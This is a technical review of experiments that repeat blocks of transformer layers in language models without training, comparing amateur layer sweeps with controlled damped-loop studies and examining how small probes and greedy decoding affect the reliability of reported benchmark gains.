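The most dramatic result came from Devstral, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. xlayn (2026), in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, repeated layers 12 to 14 and tested the model on 50 questions from each of several standard benchmarks:

| Test | Unaltered | Layers 12–14 repeated | Questions gained | Change in standard errors |
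|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, from BBH | 0.22 | 0.76 | 27 | 6.4 |
| GSM8K, strict marking | 0.48 | 0.64 | 8 | 1.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 3 | 0.7 |

The logical deduction result is far too large to be sampling noise. The GSM8K gain is borderline. It would be very unlikely by chance if the model gained eight questions and lost none, but it would not be unusual if the model gained 16 and lost eight. The MBPP gain is well within the noise.

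The unaltered Devstral's score is suspiciously low, so even a real change from it may not be a change in reasoning. The task gives clues about the order of five objects and asks which of five statements is true. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists five choices, so guessing would score 0.20. The unaltered Devstral scored one question above that. It also solved 72 per cent of the programming problems, so it seems unlikely that it could not put five objects in order at all.

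In the version xlayn ran, the model writes out its reasoning and a program then searches the text for the final answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets no marks. The unaltered model might have been solving most of the puzzles but formatting its answers badly, and the repeat might have fixed the formatting. In that case, the unaltered model's score would be close to chance only by coincidence, since a model that never gave a readable answer would score zero.

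Even strong models can lose marks on GSM8K because of how they format their answers. The calme-2.1 model scored 85.8 per cent when the scoring program insisted on the expected form and 88.9 per cent when it accepted any recognisable final number. *I tried duplicating layers in Qwen 3.5 to reduce hallucinations* describes a related problem in tests that repeated layers 0 to 3 of Qwen3.5-9B. The first sweep effectively gave the models different limits on answer length, which made the results badly misleading. Changing the token limit or the program that reads the answers could make a dramatic improvement disappear.

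Reading the 50 Devstral answers from before and after the repeat would mostly settle what improved. If the unaltered model's answers were readable but wrong, the gain is in deduction.

In a later comment, xlayn reported that the full benchmarks showed a much better GSM8K score but small losses in "the other categories", which contradicts the original claim that nothing got worse. If logical deduction was one of those categories, its jump from 0.22 to 0.76 disappeared on the full set.

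The benchmarks were also less independent of the search than the leaderboard had been, because xlayn chose the range using maths, emotions and a small reasoning probe whose questions came from the same benchmarks as the final test. Before adding that probe, xlayn had chosen ranges by maths and emotions alone, as Ng did, and the resulting models were less capable overall except at maths. This is direct evidence against Ng's assumption that a range which helps on both probes will help generally. The account is brief and the trials were few and informal, but they are the closest thing to a replication of Ng's selection method.

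### From seventeen questions to a thousand

The reasoning probe in xlayn's tool appears to have 17 questions, because its scores move in steps of 1/17, or 5.9 per cent. Several of the largest reported gains were measured on it. Repeating layers 7 to 9 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the score from 76 to 94 per cent, or from 13 correct answers to 16.

The same small steps explain some of the sharp boundaries. According to xlayn, shifting a block by one layer makes the effect vanish or reverse. The sweep of Phi-4, a 40-layer model from Microsoft, includes these three neighbours:

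| Range | Maths delta | Emotion delta (out of 100) | Reasoning questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | | | 16 of 17 |
| (6, 10) | +0.0720 | +1.88 | 15 of 17 |
| (6, 11) | +0.0762 | +1.13 | 17 of 17 |
| (6, 12) | +0.0287 | +0.90 | 16 of 17 |

The reasoning score rises from 88% to 100% and then drops to 94%, but these changes amount to only one or two questions, so they are weak evidence for a circuit with precise edges. The maths and emotion gains change more gradually. This sweep also moved the start of the range three layers at a time, so it couldn't test the effect of shifting a block by one layer.

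The combined score in that sweep adds only the emotion and reasoning deltas and leaves out maths. The range (24, 29) lost 0.158 on maths but still has a combined score of +0.55. Ranking ranges by that score uses a different standard from Ng's.

Broadway swept the Qwen3 family with the same three kinds of probe and published a repeated model at each of four sizes:

| Model | Range | Maths | Emotion | Reasoning | Equivalent in questions |
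|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | (10, 13) | +6.3% | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | (7, 10) | +9.1% | +0.94 | −6% | −1 |
| Qwen3-8B | (16, 19) | +6.7% | −1.17 | +23.5% | +4 |
| Qwen3-32B | (20, 28) | +4.5% | +0.04 | +18% | +3 |

The last column assumes a probe of 17 questions, which fits all four figures. Broadway describes the 32-billion-parameter range as nine layers, but the model grew from 64 layers to 72, so the range must be eight. Maths scores improved at every size, the most consistent result in the table, though Broadway picked each range from dozens of others based on its scores. Emotion scores hardly moved. Reasoning improved only in the two larger models, and Broadway notes that the 8-billion-parameter model started with the weakest reasoning score of the four, so it had the most room to gain.

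Two developers followed up the small probe with a larger test. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, repeated layers 2 to 4 of Mistral-7B and saw the reasoning probe leap from 29.4 to 70.6 per cent, or from five correct answers to 12. On a benchmark of 250 questions, the repeat made the model worse. Panuganti ran that benchmark on six models:

| Model | Right out of 250, unaltered | With repeat | Change in standard errors |
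|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 106 | +0.5 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 41 | 66 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 150 | 151 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 123 | 135 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 132 | 118 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 126 | 122 | −0.4 |

Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. This is the opposite of Ng's idea that only large models have separable circuits. The numbers are too small to establish Panuganti's conclusion, since only TinyLlama's gain exceeds two standard errors. Qwen2.5-1.5B also beat the 3-billion-parameter model by 27 questions, which is odd for two models of the same family. Except for some number matching on GSM8K, Panuganti's program marked an answer correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in it, and a long reply to a yes-or-no question can easily contain the right word by accident.

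The table shows that Mistral-7B's gain of seven questions out of 17 did not carry over to the 250-question test. Panuganti suggests that repeating the layers strengthened particular reasoning skills but disrupted instruction following and formatting. The results would look the same if the chosen range, one of 12 tested, had done well on the 17 questions by chance.

The largest of these follow-ups is *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, from August 2026, which tests repeating layers 16 to 19 in a newer 27-billion-parameter model. The score on the 17-question probe rose from ten correct answers to 12. On 1,006 cases from BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly, the modified model got six more right, raising its score from 82.6 to 83.2 per cent, a gain of about a third of a standard error. The score on Ng's larger emotion set fell by one point out of 100. The score on a maths probe,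 which the developer treated only as a diagnostic, fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.75.

### Where the best ranges lie

If training builds the same kind of reasoning block into every model, the block should appear in roughly the same place in independent sweeps. The table below lists each model's chosen range and its position as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Range | Layers repeated | Position |
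|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | (2, 5) | 3 | 6–16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | (3, 6) | 3 | 11–21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | (7, 10) | 3 | 11–16% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | (6, 11) | 5 | 15–28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | (7, 10) | 3 | 25–36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | (16, 20) | 4 | 25–31% |
| Devstral-24B | 40 | (12, 15) | 3 | 30–38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | (20, 28) | 8 | 31–44% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | (10, 13) | 3 | 36–46% |
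| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | (26, 34) | 8 | 41–53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | (16, 19) | 3 | 44–53% |
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | (45, 52) | 7 | 56–65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | (21, 22) | 1 | 58–61% |

None of these ranges reaches the last third of its model's layers. In most of the fuller results, repeating late layers hurts arithmetic. In xlayn's table for Phi-4, all 22 ranges that start at layer 18 or later lowered the maths score, while 12 of the 16 that start earlier raised it. In Panuganti's results, repeating layers 23 to 25 of Qwen2.5-7B kept the reasoning score at 100 per cent but cut the maths score by 33 per cent. This pattern is probably the most reliable finding of the sweeps, because it involves many ranges in several models and doesn't depend on picking the best range.

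The layer where harm begins varies between models. In Phi-4 it is less than halfway through the model, whereas the best maths gains in Qwen3-4B are at layers 21 to 27 of 36.

The ranges in the table that start at layer 2 or 3 are harder to reconcile with the three-phase hypothesis, because they should be repeating the layers that encode the input. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) used a related approach in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*. They repeated only the attention part of layers and found that repeating the first ones often helped. Either encoding finishes within two or three layers in some models, or a repeat can help even if it includes no part of a reasoning block.

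Size and family don't explain the positions either. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers, but their chosen ranges, (10, 13) and (7, 10), share no layers. The chosen range was three layers wide at both 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and one layer nearly matched eight in Qwen3.5-27B. These results don't fit xlayn's suggestion that larger models have wider circuits, which followed xlayn's finding of three layers in a 24-billion-parameter model and Ng's of seven in a 72-billion-parameter model.

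Some of this variety comes from differences in how the developers searched. Panuganti's sweeps tried only blocks of three and five layers, with starting points five layers apart, so they could not have found a seven-layer block or a single layer. Ng and the blogger tried every range. The developers also scored ranges differently, and a position chosen for reasoning may not match one chosen for arithmetic.

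Panuganti predicts the location without a sweep, by measuring how much each layer changes the hidden state and finding the early layers where the size of the change stabilizes. For Qwen3-8B, this gives layers 8 to 10. Broadway swept 117 configurations of that model and chose layers 16 to 18, and the best block that Westerhoff and colleagues found on their multiple-choice exam was layers 18 to 22. The two measured blocks share only layer 18, and neither overlaps the predicted range.

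## Controlled studies of repeating layers without training

In 2026, three research teams tested repeated layers on standard benchmarks, with controls that the amateur sweeps lacked. An undamped second pass, like Ng's, usually hurt their models, so they mostly shrank its effect or averaged it away. Their results therefore show whether a model benefits from a little more computation in its middle layers, which is not quite the same as whether a block can usefully run again on its own finished output.

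### Averaging the passes

When three undamped passes through any range lowered the WinoGrande score of Gemma 2 2B, Lys and colleagues tried to keep the hidden state near its usual course. Write *g* for one run through the range, *y*₀ for the ordinary hidden state where the loop joins the model, and *y*ₜ for the output of the *t*-th run of the loop. Their most reliable method starts each run from the average of all the states so far:

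$$\bar{y}_t = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} y_i, \qquad y_{t+1} = g(\bar{y}_t)$$

The average always includes the ordinary state, which limits how far the loop can drift. One variant mixes the latest state with *y*₀ in a fixed ratio, and another gives more weight to states that resemble *y*₀.

They picked one range per model by sweeping WinoGrande with this averaging (layers 10–13 in Gemma 2 2B) and kept it for five other benchmarks. As a control, they replaced the change made by the loop with random noise of the same size. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B, in per cent:

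| Benchmark | Unaltered | Averaged loop | Noise | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 68.75 | 69.53 | 68.51 | 1.30 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.30 | 80.01 | 79.84 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.82 | 53.41 | 52.65 | 1.46 |
| GSM8K | 25.02 | 26.00 | 24.79 | 1.19 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 74.51 | 74.70 | 74.50 | 0.43 |
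| MMLU | 53.93 | 54.49 | 53.97 | 3.57 |

All the gains are smaller than the error on the scores. The largest, 1.36 points on GSM8K with the fixed-ratio variant, is about 0.8 standard errors of the difference between scores. The larger Gemma 2 9B gained at most 0.34 points, and Llama 3 8B gained on some tests and lost on others. The unaltered Llama scored only 34.5 on MMLU, almost 20 points below the much smaller Gemma, so that measurement was probably flawed.

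The direction of the score changes is slightly more convincing than their size. Averaging raised nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged, excluding WinoGrande, which was used to choose the ranges. Across all 17 comparisons, including WinoGrande, averaging beat the noise control in 14 and lost in one. Ng's sweeps had no such control, so they could not rule out that any small change to the hidden state would sometimes help. Random changes usually did slight harm in these models, which suggests that the loop changes the hidden state in a useful direction, even if the benefit is tiny.

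### A block as one step of a differential equation

Chen and colleagues derive their damping from a method for solving differential equations. A differential equation gives the speed at which a quantity changes, depending on its current value. Euler's method follows the solution approximately by holding that speed constant for a short time *s*, then working out the new speed and taking another step:

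$$x_{\text{new}} = x + s\,F(x)$$

Let *x* be the hidden state entering a range of layers, and let *F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − *x* be the change that the range makes. With *s* = 1, Euler's method gives *x* + *F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), so one ordinary run through the range is one Euler step of length 1. Running the range *R* times without damping takes *R* such steps and arrives at time *R*, but the later layers were trained on the state at time 1.

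The proposed remedy is to take *R* steps of length 1/*R*, so that the loop still ends at time 1:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{R}\bigl(g(x_k) - x_k\bigr) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{R}\right)x_k + \frac{1}{R}\,g(x_k)$$

To see how much gentler this is, suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 1, and the range multiplies it by 1.2. One ordinary run gives 1.2, and two undamped runs give 1.44. Two damped runs each add half the usual change, which gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The exact solution of the equation at time 1 is 1.221, so the damped loop is closer to it than the ordinary run is, but all three values are nearly the same.

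In their preferred version, Chen and colleagues pull the result back further by blending it with the ordinary output *g*(*x*₀):

$$x_{\text{out}} = \beta\,g(x_0) + (1-\beta)\,x_R$$

With β = 1 the loop has no effect, and with β = 0 the model uses only the damped result. The tests on Qwen3-1.7B used β = 0.5.

The equation explains why undamped loops overshoot, but not why damped ones should help. Training fitted the later layers to the output of one full-length step, errors included, so a state closer to the exact solution is not necessarily more useful to them. If the gains came from solving the equation more accurately, better solvers should produce larger gains. Chen and colleagues tried three such solvers (midpoint, Heun and fourth-order Runge–Kutta), and all of them left Qwen3-1.7B slightly worse than with no loop. They conclude that the looped block does not behave like the smooth equation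 these solvers assume. The damped update is therefore best seen as a way to limit how much the extra computation changes the state.

### How many layers, and how many passes

To find the best width, Chen and colleagues ran damped two-pass loops of different lengths around the middle of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, and averaged the accuracy over 16 tasks:

| Layers in the loop | Range | Change in points |
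|---|---|---|
| 1 | (14, 15) | +0.18 |
| 2 | (13, 15) | +0.06 |
| 3 | (13, 16) | +0.21 |
| 4 | (12, 16) | +0.55 |
| 6 | (11, 17) | −0.82 |
| 12 | (8, 20) | −0.63 |
| 28 | (0, 28) | −27.73 |

Repeating four layers also beat repeating three in Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, though not in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The collapse when the whole model runs twice is clear, but every other difference in the table is below one point, and Chen and colleagues warn that the 16-task average is unreliable for differences that small. They learned this from two layer ranges that raised the average but lowered the score on MMLU, a larger test with about 14,000 questions. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, (8, 12) gained 1.33 points on the 16 tasks but lost 1.21 on MMLU. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, (7, 11) gained 0.92 and lost 1.38.

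Without damping, more passes severely hurt performance. Four passes through four middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B cut average accuracy by 10.2 points and raised perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from about 13 to 1,054. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives 13 tokens equal probability, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 13. In another test, accuracy fell steadily with each undamped pass and was down 17.7 points after six passes, while the damped loop remained stable for up to 24.

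The effect of two undamped passes, the case closest to Ng's method, is harder to judge from these experiments. One table lists a gain of 0.51 points for them in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, almost as much as with damping. That entry is probably a mistake, because another table gives 0.51 as the damped result, and a steady fall with each added pass is inconsistent with a gain at two.

How the KV cache was handled mattered as much as which layers were repeated. After the loop, one further run writes the cache entries that later tokens will read. If this run starts from the hidden state before the loop, it writes the same entries as the unaltered model would. If it starts from the state after the loop, the entries reflect the extra passes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro when the run started from the earlier state, but only 1.00 when it started from the later one. Starting from the later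 state did slightly better on short programming problems.

### Gains on knowledge questions

That 2.64-point rise, from 57.14 to 59.79 per cent, was the largest benchmark gain Chen and colleagues reported. The same model gained 2.01 points on GPQA and 1.06 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, gained 2.30 on ARC-Challenge. Chen and colleagues call the loop a "knowledge refiner" because its most consistent gains were on multiple-choice tests that rely heavily on knowledge.

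This counts against calling the repeated layers a reasoning circuit, at least if the label means they are used only for reasoning. Repeating a circuit used only for reasoning should help most with multi-step problems and do little for questions about which of five everyday objects fits a description.

The label "knowledge" is also doubtful. On MMLU-Pro, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and many of the questions need calculation. Chen and colleagues also report that the gains within MMLU were concentrated in science and quantitative subjects. In Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, college physics rose by 5.88 points and high-school mathematics by 5.56. These subject scores are weak evidence, though, because 5.88 points in college physics is six questions out of 102, and the average over all 57 subjects fell by 0.11 points in the same test. The benchmarks do not separate the two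 abilities well enough to support either label.

The headline gains are probably also too high. Chen and colleagues say that they used one recipe without tuning it for each test, but their appendix describes a search over about 16 configurations for each of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, or about 720 in total. The ranges, numbers of passes and cache settings in their results also vary from test to test. Choosing the best of about 16 noisy configurations will produce apparent gains even if none of them helps.

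A cleaner test on Qwen3-30B-A3B used the range (22, 25), fixed before any scoring. Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks in the main results, by 0.19 to 1.14 points and about half a point on average. A longer table in the appendix also shows a loss of 1.51 points, or three questions out of 198, on the hardest part of GPQA, and it omits tasks on which neither version of the loop helped. The real effect of a damped loop on this kind of model is therefore probably well under one point.

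A separate project provides something close to a replication. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), a language model wrote and revised looping programs for frozen image, video and text models, guided by test scores and measurements of the hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers compared the program it found with a rerun of the fixed loop from Chen and colleagues, on 4,145 questions from four science benchmarks:

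| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | More correct answers than unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.81% | |
| Fixed damped loop | 65.04% | 51 |
| Searched program | 65.48% | 69 |

When other researchers tested the fixed loop, it again gained about one point. The searched program, which loops two separate windows with a more elaborate update, answered only 18 more questions correctly than the fixed loop. That difference is about 0.4 standard errors by the cautious formula for separate samples, so the searched program may be no better. Similarly, Ng's multi-block combinations did not beat a single range on the larger question sets. The researchers call the text gains modest and uneven, and they did not measure how much computation these programs used for text.

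### When a loop only flattens the predictions

Choosing a range by benchmark scores risks fitting it to those benchmarks. Sukthanker and Cameron instead looked for loops that improved a model's predictions of held-out text, so that no benchmark answer could influence the choice. They found that a loop can lower perplexity, the obvious measure for this, without improving the model at all.

Chat models tend to be overconfident. Suppose a model always gives its first choice a probability of 98.2 per cent and the only alternative 1.8 per cent, but the first choice is right only 90 per cent of the time. Its perplexity is 1.52. Dividing both raw scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities changes the probabilities to 88.1 and 11.9 per cent and lowers the perplexity to 1.39, although the model's first choice stays the same every time. The number that divides the scores is called the temperature,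 and a higher temperature gives a flatter distribution.

Sukthanker and Cameron searched Qwen3-1.7B for the loop that gave the lowest perplexity. The best loop reduced perplexity by 17.1 per cent, but raising the temperature of the unaltered model reduced it by 27.4 per cent. With each model at its own best temperature, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2 per cent higher, and it solved 59.2 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 68.2 per cent for the unaltered model. The loop had reduced perplexity only by flattening an overconfident distribution, and it also damaged the model somewhat.

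They therefore compared candidates by calibrated perplexity, the lowest that each one reaches at any temperature *T*:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_T = \exp\Bigl(\min_{T>0} L(T)\Bigr)$$

Here *L*(*T*) is the average of −ln *p* for the correct token at temperature *T*. A loop that only rescales the scores does not improve this measure.

This simple kind of flattening can't explain Ng's gains, because greedy decoding picks the same token at any temperature. But it is a problem for sweeps that avoid grading written answers by ranking layer ranges on perplexity or the probability of the right answer.

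### Where the useful layers are

The best damped ranges tend to be near the middle of the stack. Chen and colleagues measured the centre of each range as a fraction of the model's depth, and found that the best centre was between 0.45 and 0.60 in seven of nine models. By the same measure, Ng's range in Qwen2-72B is centred at 0.60, and the four ranges Ng released for Qwen3.5-27B are centred between 0.46 and 0.52.

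This agreement is less striking than it looks. A range picked at random from all those in a deep model has its centre in the band about 27 per cent of the time, because long ranges can't be centred near either end. The search that Chen and colleagues describe considered only centres between 0.40 and 0.70, so half of the available positions were in the band. In their wider sweeps of two small Qwen3 models, the ranges with the best 16-task averages were earlier, at 0.34 and 0.30, and these were the two that failed on MMLU. The peak is also broad. In Qwen3-4B-Base, 13 of the 16 four-layer ranges they tried gave some improvement, at depths from 0.19 to 0.83.

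Sukthanker and Cameron provide better evidence, because their search used no benchmark answers. Across 26 searches with different models, objectives and random seeds, the best loops were centred at 0.47 ± 0.03 of the model's depth. They also moved a seven-layer damped loop through Qwen3-8B two layers at a time and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. Loops starting in the first seven layers destroyed the model's accuracy, those starting at layers 8 to 16 improved it, and later ones left it unchanged or reduced it. Ranking the 17 positions by calibrated perplexity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by benchmark accuracy (rank correlation 0.90).

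For Qwen3.5, the family Ng studied most closely, their search gave a different answer. In the 4B and 9B base models, which have 32 layers, it chose the first eight layers, and loops starting at layers 13 to 20 made predictions worse. Ng found the opposite in Qwen3.5-27B. The conflict might come from model size, from the difference between base and chat-trained models, or from judging loops by text prediction in one case and by short answers in the other. Eyal and colleagues found that repeating early layers also helped, perhaps because they reran only attention, so the feed-forward network did not make its change a second time. The depth rule is therefore a tendency in some model families rather than a property of all transformers.

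The rule also doesn't depend on the process Ng imagines. In Ng's recipe comparison, the second pass works on the finished result of the first, but in a damped two-pass loop it starts from a state with only half of the first pass's change. If Ng's account were the whole explanation, halving the change should spoil the effect, and there would be little reason for the best location to stay in the middle.

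### Two tests of whether a loop is worth having

A looped model does more computation than the original, so even a real gain may be a poor use of that computation. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore set two tests. The equal-parameter test compares the looped model *L* with its twin *U*, which has the same weights or has had identical training, but no loop:

$$\Delta_{\text{param}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \mathrm{Acc}(U)$$

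The equal-computation test compares it with the most accurate unlooped alternative that costs no more to run, such as the twin with a larger allowance of tokens for its answer:

$$\Delta_{\text{FLOP}} = \mathrm{Acc}(L) - \max_{\mathrm{cost}(e)\,\le\,\mathrm{cost}(L)} \mathrm{Acc}(e)$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that make up the cost. A loop must pass both tests to be worthwhile.

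The first two rows below are for Qwen3-8B without training, using a damped loop over seven middle layers and extra runs of one feed-forward network. The other models were trained to use their loops in a short fine-tune. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the loop had no effect.

| Model | Benchmark | Without loop | With loop | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
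| Qwen3-8B, no training | GSM8K | 89.4% | 91.4% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, no training | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned | Average of both | 44.2% | 48.3% | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | Average of both | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | Average of both | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

The gain on MATH-500 is three questions. The gain on GSM8K is borderline but may well be real, since a larger loop significantly improved both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. That loop slowed the model by an estimated factor of 1.74. The benefit was inconsistent across model sizes. Loops chosen in the same way made little difference to the 1.7B and 14B models. They raised the 32B model's scores on all six tasks, but only by 0.4 to 1.7 points, and evaluation took 2.9 times as long.

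Other uses of the extra computation did better on hard problems. On MATH-500, the larger loop added less than one point and took 1.7 times as long. Switching to Qwen3-14B added four to five points, and so did taking the most common of several answers sampled from the 8B model. However, a loop needs no extra memory for weights, which matters on a phone or a gaming card.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained Qwen3-8B briefly on 33 million tokens, with and without the loop. Before this training, one loop had raised the GSM8K score from 88.7 to 92.0 per cent. Training raised both versions' scores and left them within a point of each other, so a little ordinary training can apparently provide the same gain as the loop.

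The 0.8-billion-parameter model was the only one to pass both tests. Small models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens without answering, and part of the gain came from the loop making this less common. A rule that cut off the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit raised the *unlooped* model's score from 44 to 54 per cent, well above the looped model's 48 per cent without the rule. With the rule applied to both, the looped model still scored higher. On GSM8K problems that both versions finished without the rule, the looped model was right 79.1 per cent of the time, against 75.6 per cent for the unlooped model. The loop therefore improved both the accuracy of the answers and the chance of reaching one, and the total score combined these two effects.

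### Why Ng's undamped repeats could still help

Sukthanker and Cameron challenge Ng's method most directly with a comparison within Qwen3-8B. A second pass through layers 13 to 19 was harmless or slightly helpful with damping, but without it the MATH-500 score fell from 76.3 to 54.0 per cent. Ng's RYS-XLarge repeats the same number of layers, also with two passes, but it improved on five of six benchmarks.

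A model's training may determine how well it tolerates such a repeat. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters in the usual way and grew two others of the same size from shallower networks by copying middle layers during training. They then repeated four-layer blocks in the finished models without damping. On a simple word-copying test, some repeats doubled the accuracy of the grown models, although they had not been trained to loop. The ordinary model rarely improved. A single repeat brought most of the benefit, a second usually added a little, and further ones often reduced it. Layers that started as copies of one another probably still read and write similar states, which would make it easier for a block to process its own output.

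The undamped results now look like this:

| Source | Model | Layers repeated | Total passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | calme-2.1, 72B | 7 of 80 | 2 | +1.1 points, average of six benchmarks |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 2 | −22.3 points on MATH-500 |
| Kapl and colleagues | Ordinary 1.7B model | 4 of 24 | 2 or more | Rarely a gain |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Every range | 3 | Every score on WinoGrande fell |
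| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 4 middle layers | 4 | −10.2 points on average |

The number of passes explains some of the disagreement, since the results for three and four passes don't show what two passes would have done. But it can't explain the Qwen3-8B result, which also came from two passes.

The share of the model that repeats is a better candidate explanation there. Seven layers are 9 per cent of an 80-layer model but 19 per cent of a 36-layer one, so the jump back where the repeat begins is probably larger in the smaller model. Ng's four final ranges in Qwen3.5-27B also cover at most an eighth of its layers. This is a guess, and the amateur sweep of Qwen3-4B counts against it, because its best range repeated 22 of 36 layers.

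Ng also picked the best of thousands of undamped ranges, whereas Sukthanker and Cameron took seven layers that suited a damped loop and removed the damping. A better undamped range may well exist in Qwen3-8B, perhaps layers 18 to 22, which Westerhoff and colleagues identified. Lucky selection can't fully explain RYS-XLarge's leaderboard results, since Ng did not use the leaderboard's questions in the search.

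The type of test also matters. Ng's probes require answers of only a few tokens, which a model slightly damaged by a repeat may still get right. A solution to a MATH-500 problem can run to hundreds of tokens, each passing through the altered layers, so small errors can accumulate. Lys and colleagues scored most of their multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, so repeating layers could not raise those scores merely by improving the format of an answer, as it could on Ng's maths probe.

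The evidence is compatible with a modest gain from Ng's best ranges, and the one-point rise of RYS-XLarge on the leaderboard is about as large as the gains from damped loops. It doesn't support the idea that middle blocks in general can run twice without harm. None of the three teams tested a model as large as Qwen2-72B, so the natural next experiment would compare repeating its layers 45 to 51 with damping, repeating them without damping, and replacing the second pass with matched noise.

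### Models trained to loop

Many of these difficulties disappear when a model learns to loop during training. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced in November 2026, has 78 layers and runs the middle 28 twice, for 106 layer passes per token. The repeated layers make up 36 per cent of the stack, compared with 14 per cent (four of 28 layers) for the block that did best in the width test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A separate gate for each pass controls how much of a layer's update enters the residual stream, so the model can learn how much to damp each pass. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, and a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA runs a core of 20 layers twice, feeding the output of the first eight layers back in before each pass. Models can also learn to loop late in training. When Kapl and colleagues made their ordinary model repeat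 layers 8 to 11 during the last 15 per cent of its training, it scored 12.6 per cent on GSM8K, against 10.6 per cent with the same data and no loop. One of the models they had grown by copying layers scored 17.4 per cent with the loop and 13.3 per cent without it.

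## How much a probe of sixteen questions can show

The maps of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-4B are based on just 16 questions per probe. The blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things saw no need to test for variance because greedy decoding gives the same answers on every run. That is correct for reruns of the same questions, but the scores could still change with different ones.

### Repeatable answers, different questions

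Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of error: prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, its score typically varies by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a new set could easily reverse their order.

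Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling answers but can increase the noise from the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all possible true-or-false questions. If the model samples one answer to each question, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and 1/12 from the choice of question. With greedy decoding, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the variance from sampling disappears, but the variance from the choice of question triples to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, but rerunning the test on the same questions no longer reveals any of it.

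Greedy decoding also doesn't remove luck from a comparison between two models. Wang calls the method brittle because it makes answers repeatable only for one exact model. If the unaltered model gives a wrong digit a slightly higher probability than the right one, almost any small change to the hidden state might reverse their order. Repeating some layers would then raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic in general.

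### The error on an average gain

Since the altered and unaltered models answer the same questions, one can compare them question by question. If *d*ᵢ is the change in score on question *i*, the average change and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose the changes have a standard deviation *s*_d of 0.3, which gives a standard error of 0.3/√16 = 0.075. By Miller's formula for planning an evaluation, a range chosen in advance would need a true gain of about 0.21 for the result to have an 80 per cent chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level. Qwen3.5-27B could gain at most 0.124 on maths. Detecting a gain of 0.03 would take about 785 questions.

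The value 0.3 is invented, because Ng reports only averages. The largest maths gain in the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, +0.1203, could have come about in very different ways:

| Questions that improve (the rest unchanged) | Gain on each | *s*_d | Standard error | Gain in standard errors | Chance that all changes are gains, if gains and losses are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.082 | 1.5 | 1 in 4 |
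| 4 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.054 | 2.2 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.031 | 3.9 | 1 in 256 |

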